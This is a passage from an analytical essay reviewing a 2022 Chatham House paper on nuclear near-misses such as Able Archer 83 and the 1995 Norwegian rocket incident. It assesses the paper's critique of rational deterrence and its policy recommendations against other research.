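Unal and colleagues write that KGB headquarters sent its posts an urgent telegram about NATO's readiness on 8 or 9 November, and that the Soviet Union moved missiles and raised the readiness of its air units "in response". But the air units had already been on alert for almost a week by then, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account.

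The start of the exercise is also uncertain. Unal and colleagues give 2 November in one place and 7 November in another, while Perroots remembered 3 November. A letter republished by Unredacted as *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites an air force report written after the exercise to dispute the dates of 2 to 11 November. Miles dates the exercise from 7 to 11 November. If Miles is right, the alert began five days before the exercise, perhaps in anticipation of it or in response to the preliminary messages.

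### Perroots's advice

Perroots told General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of real American forces. Perroots replied that they should watch carefully but did not have enough evidence to justify a higher alert, and Minter took the advice.

Perroots had not known the full extent of the Soviet alert. On 2 December another report revealed that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also been on alert, including preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Marshal Kutakhov, the chief of the Soviet Air Forces, had given the order. Looking back in 1989, Perroots was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known this.

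Unal and colleagues quote a 1990 intelligence review which concluded that Perroots had acted on "instinct, not informed guidance", and they compare this with Petrov's gut feeling. But Perroots gave an ordinary reason for his advice, that the evidence was too weak. Unal and colleagues also write that he and Minter departed from standard procedure by not alerting their superiors. They may have, but Perroots did report to his own commander, so he was hardly acting alone or defying the system.

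The American warning system failed for fairly mundane reasons. The centre in Germany that should have assessed the threat did not receive the most sensitive intercepts electronically. The Soviet air force had also secretly stopped routine flying, but analysts could always explain the lack of flights. The halt began on a Wednesday night, so the first two quiet days were followed by a weekend, and the Monday after that was the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Analysts raised a warning on about 9 November, after photographs showed armed fighters on alert in East Germany.

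Unal and colleagues call the failure an "unknown unknown" and suggest that its cause may not have been human. But people had decided who received the intercepts, and Perroots later changed that arrangement. He also suggested moving the exercise, because it could coincide with the holiday every year. The failure is closer to what the paper calls a complicated problem, which careful analysis and better procedure can fix.

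The case also complicates the paper's view that better communication reduces danger. If the second report had arrived in time, Perroots might have recommended an alert, and Soviet commanders might have taken that as confirmation of their fears. In its reply to the memorandum, the CIA argued for more information. It said that without timely and accurate warning, another officer in the same position might recommend a precautionary alert, which could have serious consequences. Both concerns seem reasonable. A raw report that Soviet crews were preparing nuclear weapons could have been dangerous by itself but might have been reassuring if it came with a good assessment of Soviet intentions.

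Perroots's decision to wait for better evidence was sensible given what he knew, though Unal and colleagues attribute it largely to luck. They cite the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who argues that people have failed to learn how much luck has mattered in nuclear crises. If luck played a part, it was that the alarming half of the evidence arrived a month late and so had not reached Perroots by 5 November. A government can train officers to ask for more evidence, but it cannot rely on a similar delay in another crisis.

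### Was there a war scare?

In May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Perroots disagreed, and his 1989 memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. The board interviewed more than 75 people and reported in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer". It thought at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, in *Countdown to Declassification* (2013), went further, arguing that the Kremlin had feared an imminent full-scale war.

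Miles replies that the beliefs of American officials are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. Using East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with Soviet officials, he makes several points against a war scare:

- East German intelligence knew the scenario in advance and described the nuclear phase as part of the exercise.
- East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO reported no preparations for war.
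- The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the loss of Flight 007, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic matters.
- The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a disguised attack would have been most likely.
- The link between RYaN and the exercise depends on Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegram he described.

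Gordievsky did not know about the air force alert, so his account and the intercepts are separate pieces of evidence. Neither shows that the fears he described caused the alert.

Miles is more convincing about the political leadership. It is hard to believe that the Politburo expected a nuclear attack and left no trace of it, even if Russian archives are closed and officials might not want to admit to panic. But he explains the alert partly as a signal to Washington that Soviet forces were ready, which fits poorly with the Perroots memorandum. The Soviet air force secretly grounded its aircraft, and American intelligence took a month to learn how far the nuclear preparations had gone, so Washington would have mostly missed such a signal. It seems more likely that military commanders were taking serious precautions, which they could have done without anyone in the Politburo expecting war.

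The memorandum was not available to Miles in 2020. Unal and colleagues date its declassification to 2015, but the State Department first published it in February 2021, as the National Security Archive announced at the time. A month later, Miles (2021) defended his position in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

Newer documents have not settled the dispute. In November 2025 the National Security Archive published a CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact expected a nuclear war to begin. The CIA analysts believed that Soviet doctrine favoured pre-emption and allowed launch on warning, whereas Unal and colleagues think the Soviet Union would have waited until it was under attack. But the analysts could not say how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had used it for their own purposes. The Archive also reported that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer,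 including the Perroots memorandum, from its official history. In a 2023 review in *Able Archer*, Fraise and colleagues concluded that only further research could establish how close the exercise came to causing a nuclear war.

Unal and colleagues set this debate aside, but write that either side could "easily" have been provoked into a nuclear attack. In their alternative pathway, an American alert leads to a Soviet response and then possibly a first strike. This is plausible if Soviet commanders were waiting for signs of an attack. If they were taking precautions during an exercise whose script their allies had already read, an American alert would have been unwelcome but probably not disastrous. How critical Perroots's decision was therefore depends on which account is right.

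Unal and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union would probably not have misinterpreted the exercise if NATO had told it about the unusual parts. But if Warsaw Pact intelligence already knew the script, a notice would have added less than they suppose. It might still have helped commanders who had not seen the intelligence, and it would have taken NATO little effort.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but it did not cover scientific rockets. Norway's foreign ministry had therefore written to neighbouring countries on 21 December, giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February.

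Accounts differ on what happened to the letter in Russia. In one, the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff. In another, from the US senator Pat Roberts, it got lost in the mail. Unal and colleagues cannot establish which is true, but they conclude that the operators at the Olenegorsk radar station in the Arctic did not have the information.

The rocket was much larger than earlier Norwegian ones and used a stage from a retired American missile. On radar it resembled a Trident II, which American submarines carry. Russian officials also considered whether a single missile might be meant to disable their radars with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, before a larger attack. In 1983 Petrov had taken a small number of missiles as a reason for doubt, but that reasoning would not have helped here, because an officer would expect such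 an attack to start with one missile.

Unal and colleagues call the operators' assessment "fallacious" and present it as human error. This seems harsh, since the operators saw an unfamiliar rocket that looked like a missile and nobody had told them to expect it. The more important failure was that the warning in Norway's letter, if the letter arrived, never got to the radar station. Norway had given notice, as the paper recommends, but notice is of little use unless it reaches the radar operators.

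In the best-known version, aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the Cheget, a briefcase for communicating a launch authorisation, within minutes. It was reportedly the first time a Russian or Soviet leader had activated it in an alert. Unal and colleagues repeat this version but doubt it. Experts they interviewed confidentially said that officials staged the activation the next day so that Yeltsin could display the readiness of his forces.

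Readers cannot check those interviews, and the paper does not establish which of the two versions is correct. If officials staged the activation, Yeltsin may not have faced any decision while the rocket was in the air, and the paper's statement that the Russian authorities "ultimately decided not to launch" may be inaccurate.

The third critical node was the deliberations of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who each had a Cheget briefcase. Unal and colleagues also do not know whether one briefcase was enough to order a launch. They quote Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, who said that the president's authorisation was only permission and that no launch could happen without the military. They list the nodes for this incident but do not outline how any of them would have led to nuclear use.

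### What the three cases can show

Unal and colleagues included the rocket as a calmer case to contrast with the two from 1983. By January 1995 the Cold War was over, and Russia had recently agreed with the United States and Britain to stop aiming nuclear missiles at one another.

| Incident | Political tension | Main source of error | Who made the key judgment | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
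| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | High | Satellite system | Petrov | Whether leaders would have launched on a satellite alarm |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | High, though Perroots recalled nothing unusual in Europe | Possible Soviet misreading of an exercise, and late American intelligence | Perroots and Minter | Whether the Soviet Union feared an attack |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Low | Notification that did not reach radar operators | Unclear | When Yeltsin became involved |

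The comparison shows that a false alarm can occur when relations are good. It cannot show how much tension affects the response, because the incidents also differ in their equipment, their leaders and the kind of error involved. The dispute over Yeltsin makes that effect even harder to judge. If he received the briefcase within minutes, friendly relations did not keep the alarm from reaching him, but if officials staged the scene later, the calmer climate may have helped to stop it at a lower level.

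The table also shows a difference in perception that the paper could have made more use of. Perroots remembered the Able Archer scenario as deliberately uncontroversial and the atmosphere in Europe as no tenser than normal, but Soviet air commanders were preparing nuclear weapons. An analyst who knows that an exercise is harmless may find it hard to imagine how it looks to the other side, even without any shortage of information.

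All three incidents ended without nuclear use, but three safe outcomes would be weak evidence about the reliability of human judgment even if the incidents had been chosen at random. Suppose judgment fails in a proportion q of serious alarms, and that alarms are independent. Three randomly chosen alarms would then all end safely with probability (1 − q)³, which is about 73% if judgment fails one time in ten and still 12.5% if it fails half the time.

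The selection of incidents isn't random, because an incident counts as near nuclear use only if nobody used nuclear weapons. All cases chosen this way end safely, whatever the value of q. The three incidents can illustrate how people avoided a mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how often people make one.

Flight 007 would have been a useful fourth case for this reason. The Soviet Union shot it down in the same month as Petrov's alarm, acting on ambiguous sensor data with little time. Nuclear launch decisions involve more people and stronger safeguards than an order to shoot down one aircraft, so the failure rate for such orders would not apply to them. But comparing the two incidents could have suggested why Petrov's doubts stopped an alarm while another Soviet officer's report of flashing lights did not prevent the shootdown.

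## The critique of rational deterrence and the paper's recommendations

For Unal and colleagues, the three incidents are mainly evidence against the way governments think about deterrence. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Deterrence policy assumes that leaders will rank the possible outcomes and choose rationally among them, even in a crisis.
- People in crises often have unstable preferences, biases they are unaware of, and a poor grasp of probability.
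- A policy built on rational choice alone is therefore unsafe.

Borrie, Rost Rublee and colleagues had already questioned the same assumptions in *Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2020), a Chatham House collection that Unal and Afina edited with Patricia Lewis. The 2022 paper takes its summary of the psychology from Borrie's essay, but Borrie is more cautious about what follows from the psychological findings.

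### Borrie's evidence and his concession

One of Borrie's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject low ones to punish unfairness. This counts against a simple model of self-interest, but the same willingness to punish may also help deterrence. Retaliation would bring little benefit to a country that a nuclear attack had already destroyed, so an attacker might hope that a rational victim wouldn't retaliate. Attacking is more dangerous if the victim would take revenge even at its own expense.

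Borrie gets another finding backwards. He writes that people take more risks when they might gain something and fewer when they fear a loss. Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported roughly the opposite in 1979. When they offered people a certain 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the certain sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the gamble, even though its average loss was 3,200. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023) states the finding correctly. The direction matters because a leader who is losing a war may gamble on nuclear escalation to avoid defeat, whereas Borrie's version implies that the prospect of defeat would make that leader more careful.

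Borrie also argues that people treat unlikely events as impossible, and that the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 does not prove that deterrence works. He is right about the second point, because even with a 1% chance of nuclear use every year, the chance of getting through 75 years without it would have been 47%.

The claim about policy is the weakest part of the argument. Borrie concedes that rational models were "never fully dominant in nuclear deterrence policymaking". The theory came after the weapons, neither superpower fully accepted mutual assured destruction, and officials worried about miscalculation throughout the Cold War. Unal and colleagues omit this when they write that deterrence rested "primarily" on the assumption of rational decisions. Governments that set up hotlines after the Cuban missile crisis did not rely on rational choice alone. The conclusion is therefore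 correct, but it applies fully to few policies.

Borrie's own conclusion is easier to defend. He says nobody knows whether leaders in a future crisis will share a rationality, and asks whether deterrence is still worth the risk. Answering that would require comparing the risks of deterrence with those of disarmament, which his short essay does not attempt.

### Irrational leaders and misinformed ones

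Unal and colleagues tend to conflate irrationality with misinformation, but a leader who acts on a false report may be rational. The Russian radar operators in 1995, for example, merely lacked information.

An example with invented numbers shows that misinformation alone can lead a rational leader to start a war. Suppose that a country loses 80 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If the leader believes that the chance of an attack is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, while striking has a loss of 80 whatever the other side intended. A rational leader therefore strikes once p passes 80%. At 10%, the expected loss from waiting is only 10, and striking would be absurd. If a false report then convinces the leader that the chance is 90%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 90, so the leader strikes.

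By Bayes' rule, a leader who starts out thinking the probability of an attack is 10%, or odds of one to nine, would need a report 36 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't to reach 80%, or odds of four to one. A leader who starts at 50% would need a report only four times as likely. Political tension can raise the starting probability, and so make a weak false alarm dangerous even when everybody reasons correctly.

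Misinformation and irrationality need different remedies. Better sensors and advance notice would help a misinformed leader, but training against bias would do little for one who reasons well from a false report. Weapons that can survive an attack help in both cases because they reduce the advantage of striking first. If striking first meant a loss of 99 instead of 80, the leader would have to be more than 99% sure of an attack to justify it. Maria Rost Rublee, writing in the collection by Borrie and colleagues, warns that cyberattacks on missiles and command systems could have the reverse effect. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has more reason to fire early.

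In practice the two problems overlap, since a biased person can misread good information. Operation RYaN probably had both, with exaggerated fears in Moscow and a rule that kept the doubts of officers abroad out of their reports.

### How defenders of deterrence reply

Deterrence may need much less rationality than its critics suppose. Someone who is very bad at probability can still understand that a nuclear war would destroy the capital. Borrie reports that the economist Thomas Schelling and others expected the scale of the catastrophe to make both sides very cautious, but answers that people differ in what they consider careful, and that an isolated leadership such as North Korea's might prefer nuclear use to losing power. The example above also suggests that fear of devastation discourages a leader from starting a war when no attack seems near, but becomes a reason to strike first once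 an attack seems almost certain.

Schelling also explained how a state could make a credible threat when carrying it out would be suicidal. The state can take steps, such as putting forces on alert, that create some risk of a nuclear war neither side wants, rather than threaten to start one on purpose. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a challenger values a disputed territory at 20 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A crisis with a 3% chance of war then carries an expected loss of 30, which is more than the territory is worth, so the challenger should back down.

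Deterrence theorists therefore did not simply assume that leaders would stay in control. But Schelling's threat depends on people judging small risks well, which they seem to do badly. A challenger who treats a 3% risk as zero will not back down, and the 3% risk remains. Unal and colleagues touch on this when they observe that experts disagree about whether complexity in nuclear systems adds danger or helps deter attacks through uncertainty, but they leave the question for future research.

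Political scientists debated the rational model in the journal *World Politics* in 1989. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended it as a theory of how states behave, which does not require leaders to do the calculations in their heads. They also objected that its critics mostly studied crises, where deterrence had already partly failed, and so could not tell how often deterrence succeeded. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that the theory made unrealistic assumptions about leaders, for instance by ignoring the domestic pressures on them.

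Achen and Snidal's objection about the choice of cases is strong. It also applies to the 2022 paper, because a study of alarms and scares cannot show how deterrence performs the rest of the time. Their defence of the theory as a description of behaviour is less reassuring, because although a theory that is right about most states most of the time would be a success in most of political science, a single exception could be catastrophic with nuclear weapons.

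### What Unal and colleagues recommend

The recommendations are milder than the critique. Most would make deterrence less prone to error, and Unal and colleagues do not ask states to give it up.

The most abstract proposal, "system of systems" thinking, comes from a 1984 article by the systems scientist Michael Jackson and a co-author, who classified problems by how complex the system is and how much the participants agree. Unal and colleagues describe nuclear policy as "pluralistic", meaning that states have compatible basic interests, such as avoiding nuclear use, but different values and beliefs. They conclude that states need room for open disagreement before they can compromise.

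The article, *Towards a System of Systems Methodologies*, offered a system for choosing among methodologies, which is not quite what the paper's phrase suggests. A more serious problem is that Jackson later added "coercive" relationships, in which interests conflict and power decides the outcome. Rivals who threaten each other with nuclear weapons seem to fit that description at least partly, and debate alone may not help them much.

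The recommendation on training duty officers follows more directly from the incidents. Unal and colleagues want training to go beyond procedures and checklists to critical thinking, so that officers can tell instinct from evidence when they have only minutes to assess an alarm. They draw partly on the practice of Rahul Jandial, a neurosurgeon who advised them and who mentally rehearses operations, including ones that go wrong. Rehearsal takes few resources and is probably useful. But surgeons also operate regularly and find out what worked. No early-warning officer has ever faced a real nuclear attack and learned from the result, so training might make officers calmer without making their judgments more accurate.

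The paper also recommends a "circular system of information", with several reporting channels and feedback, so that no single office can discard an important report and junior staff can raise objections in peacetime. The reason is sound, since missing information mattered in both the Able Archer and rocket incidents. The danger is that one report arriving by two routes will be mistaken for two reports, an error intelligence analysts call circular reporting. Suppose a leader starts at 10% and receives a report that is seven times as likely if an attack is coming. Counting the report once raises the probability to about 44%, but counting it twice raises it to about 84%, which is past the threshold for striking first in the earlier example. To prevent this, each report would have to be labelled with its original source.

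The proposal for risk reduction centres is the most practical. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up such centres in their capitals to exchange notices of missile launches and other messages. Russia and Norway had no equivalent in 1995, and still had none when the paper appeared. Unal and colleagues want centres that link nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, because presidential hotlines do little to prevent misunderstandings at lower levels. A permanent office would be harder to overlook than a letter, but launch notices would still have to be passed on to radar stations.

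People must also trust a channel enough to use it. Neither superpower used the existing hotline during the two 1983 incidents. India and Pakistan agreed on a nuclear hotline in 2004, but Messmer and colleagues question how effective it can be while the two governments distrust each other.

Unal and colleagues ask governments to be more open about past incidents so that others can learn from them. American experience gives this some support. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly carried six nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana. The incident became public, and the air force changed its handling rules, for example by requiring placards on weapons in storage. But Messmer and colleagues also warn that harsh punishment leads staff to hide mistakes, and a government cannot publish mistakes that its officers never report.

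The main recommendation for researchers is to bring mathematical modellers and complexity scientists together with nuclear experts to find new options and reduce "tribalism" in the field. Unal and colleagues also suggest that states jointly examine their nuclear postures for bias and noise. But several states keep their postures ambiguous on purpose and may not want to explain them to rivals.

### Ford's different conclusions

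At the Chatham House event in December 2021, Ford had already drawn rather different advice from complexity. Ford's first lesson was to keep the number of nuclear states small. Two nuclear states have only one relationship to manage, but nine have 36 pairs, and a tenth state would add nine more. Not every pair is hostile, but the number of ways a crisis can spread grows quickly. The same reasoning would favour existing nuclear states giving up their weapons, though Ford uses it only to argue for non-proliferation.

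Ford also wants more flexible treaties. Negotiators often treat a treaty as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. In a complex environment, changes in technology and in other countries' forces keep altering what each side needs, so a fixed treaty can become outdated. Ford suggests expiry dates, room to adjust forces within limits, and rules that ban a harmful effect whatever technology causes it.

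The paper also suggests an escalation clause. For example, a treaty might limit two states to 1,000 warheads each but allow them 1,200 if a third state passes 500 (the numbers are invented). The clause would make it safer for the two states to accept a limit, but it might also create a feedback loop if the third state responded to the 400 extra warheads by building more of its own.

Ford's defence of redundant arsenals contrasts most sharply with the 2022 paper. A state with land-based missiles, submarines and bombers can still retaliate if an adversary learns to defeat one of them, and having several types of warhead limits the damage from a technical fault. Ford therefore warns against cutting arsenals to a bare minimum. Redundancy reduces the advantage of striking first, but it also adds weapons and procedures that can interact badly, and Leveson worries about accidents caused by such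 interactions.

Ford agrees with Unal and colleagues about the value of information and frank discussion between states. Otherwise, the policy each draws from complexity seems to depend on which danger they fear more, and complexity science doesn't establish which is greater. Unal and colleagues worry mostly about error, while Ford worries more about an adversary who cheats or gains a sudden advantage.

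### What followed

Chatham House continued its work on the subject with a 2023 study by Messmer and colleagues, produced with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. Cournoyer worked on both papers, and the later one cites the earlier one on Petrov and on unquestioning obedience to procedure. Messmer and colleagues consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries and interviewed eight of them at length, all former senior officials from nuclear-armed states.

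Unal and colleagues recommend tools such as the "premortem", in which a group imagines that a plan has failed and works backwards to find the cause. They also built a sample calibration exercise in which participants judge whether statements are true and say how sure they are. Someone who claims 90% certainty but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident. The exercise is only an illustration, and the study relied on interviews and discussion, so it did not measure whether such tools improve nuclear decisions.

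Some of the former officials had found senior people hard to train, because senior people thought they no longer needed training. The officials suggested incentives, such as access to the top decision-maker. The 2022 paper's training proposal concentrates on duty officers. Junior staff are easier to train, but this focus is awkward because leaders decide whether to launch.

Messmer and colleagues also advise states to make warning systems less prone to false alarms, arguing that there have been many false alarms and no missed attacks. But nobody has launched a nuclear attack since these systems came into service, so there was nothing for them to miss. A better argument would have been that attacks are so rare that most alarms are false even in a reliable system.

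The European Leadership Network has come closer to building a model. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) propose "digital twins" of nuclear decision-making. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine, kept up to date with live data. The network and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute tested a basic prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025.

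Pogrebna and colleagues hope that digital twins could replay incidents such as the 1983 false alarm with one variable changed, much as the 2022 paper does in words with its critical nodes. But a program can only compute the consequences of the rules its designers give it, so it could not show whether Soviet leaders would have launched. Pogrebna and colleagues also wrongly attribute the alarm to radar in their brief.

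*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop in which groups played the same simulated crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third kept these but added warnings at points where bias might arise. Participants identified seven biases, including the illusion of control and the assumption that adversaries always act in bad faith. They tended to trust the AI when it supported their views and dismiss it when it didn't.

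Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias, which makes it less surprising that they found it. A proper test of the warnings would need some groups to play the third round without them.

The digital twin project builds on the network's own framework for assessing new technologies. Unal and colleagues had cited an earlier workshop report from the network, which gives the project some connection to their Chatham House work, but the shared subject does not show that their paper influenced the project.

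It is unclear whether any government has adopted the 2022 proposals. In April 2025 Pogrebna and colleagues were still urging nuclear states to discuss whether they could use digital twins, while warning that states might misuse them to prepare for war. The German foreign ministry funded the network's project but does not necessarily use the results. Some related practices predate the paper. NATO was already announcing its exercises, and the British defence ministry had published a handbook in 2021 on "red-teaming", in which staff argue against a plan to test it. If a government began training its officers along these lines, it would be hard to trace the decision to Unal and colleagues.
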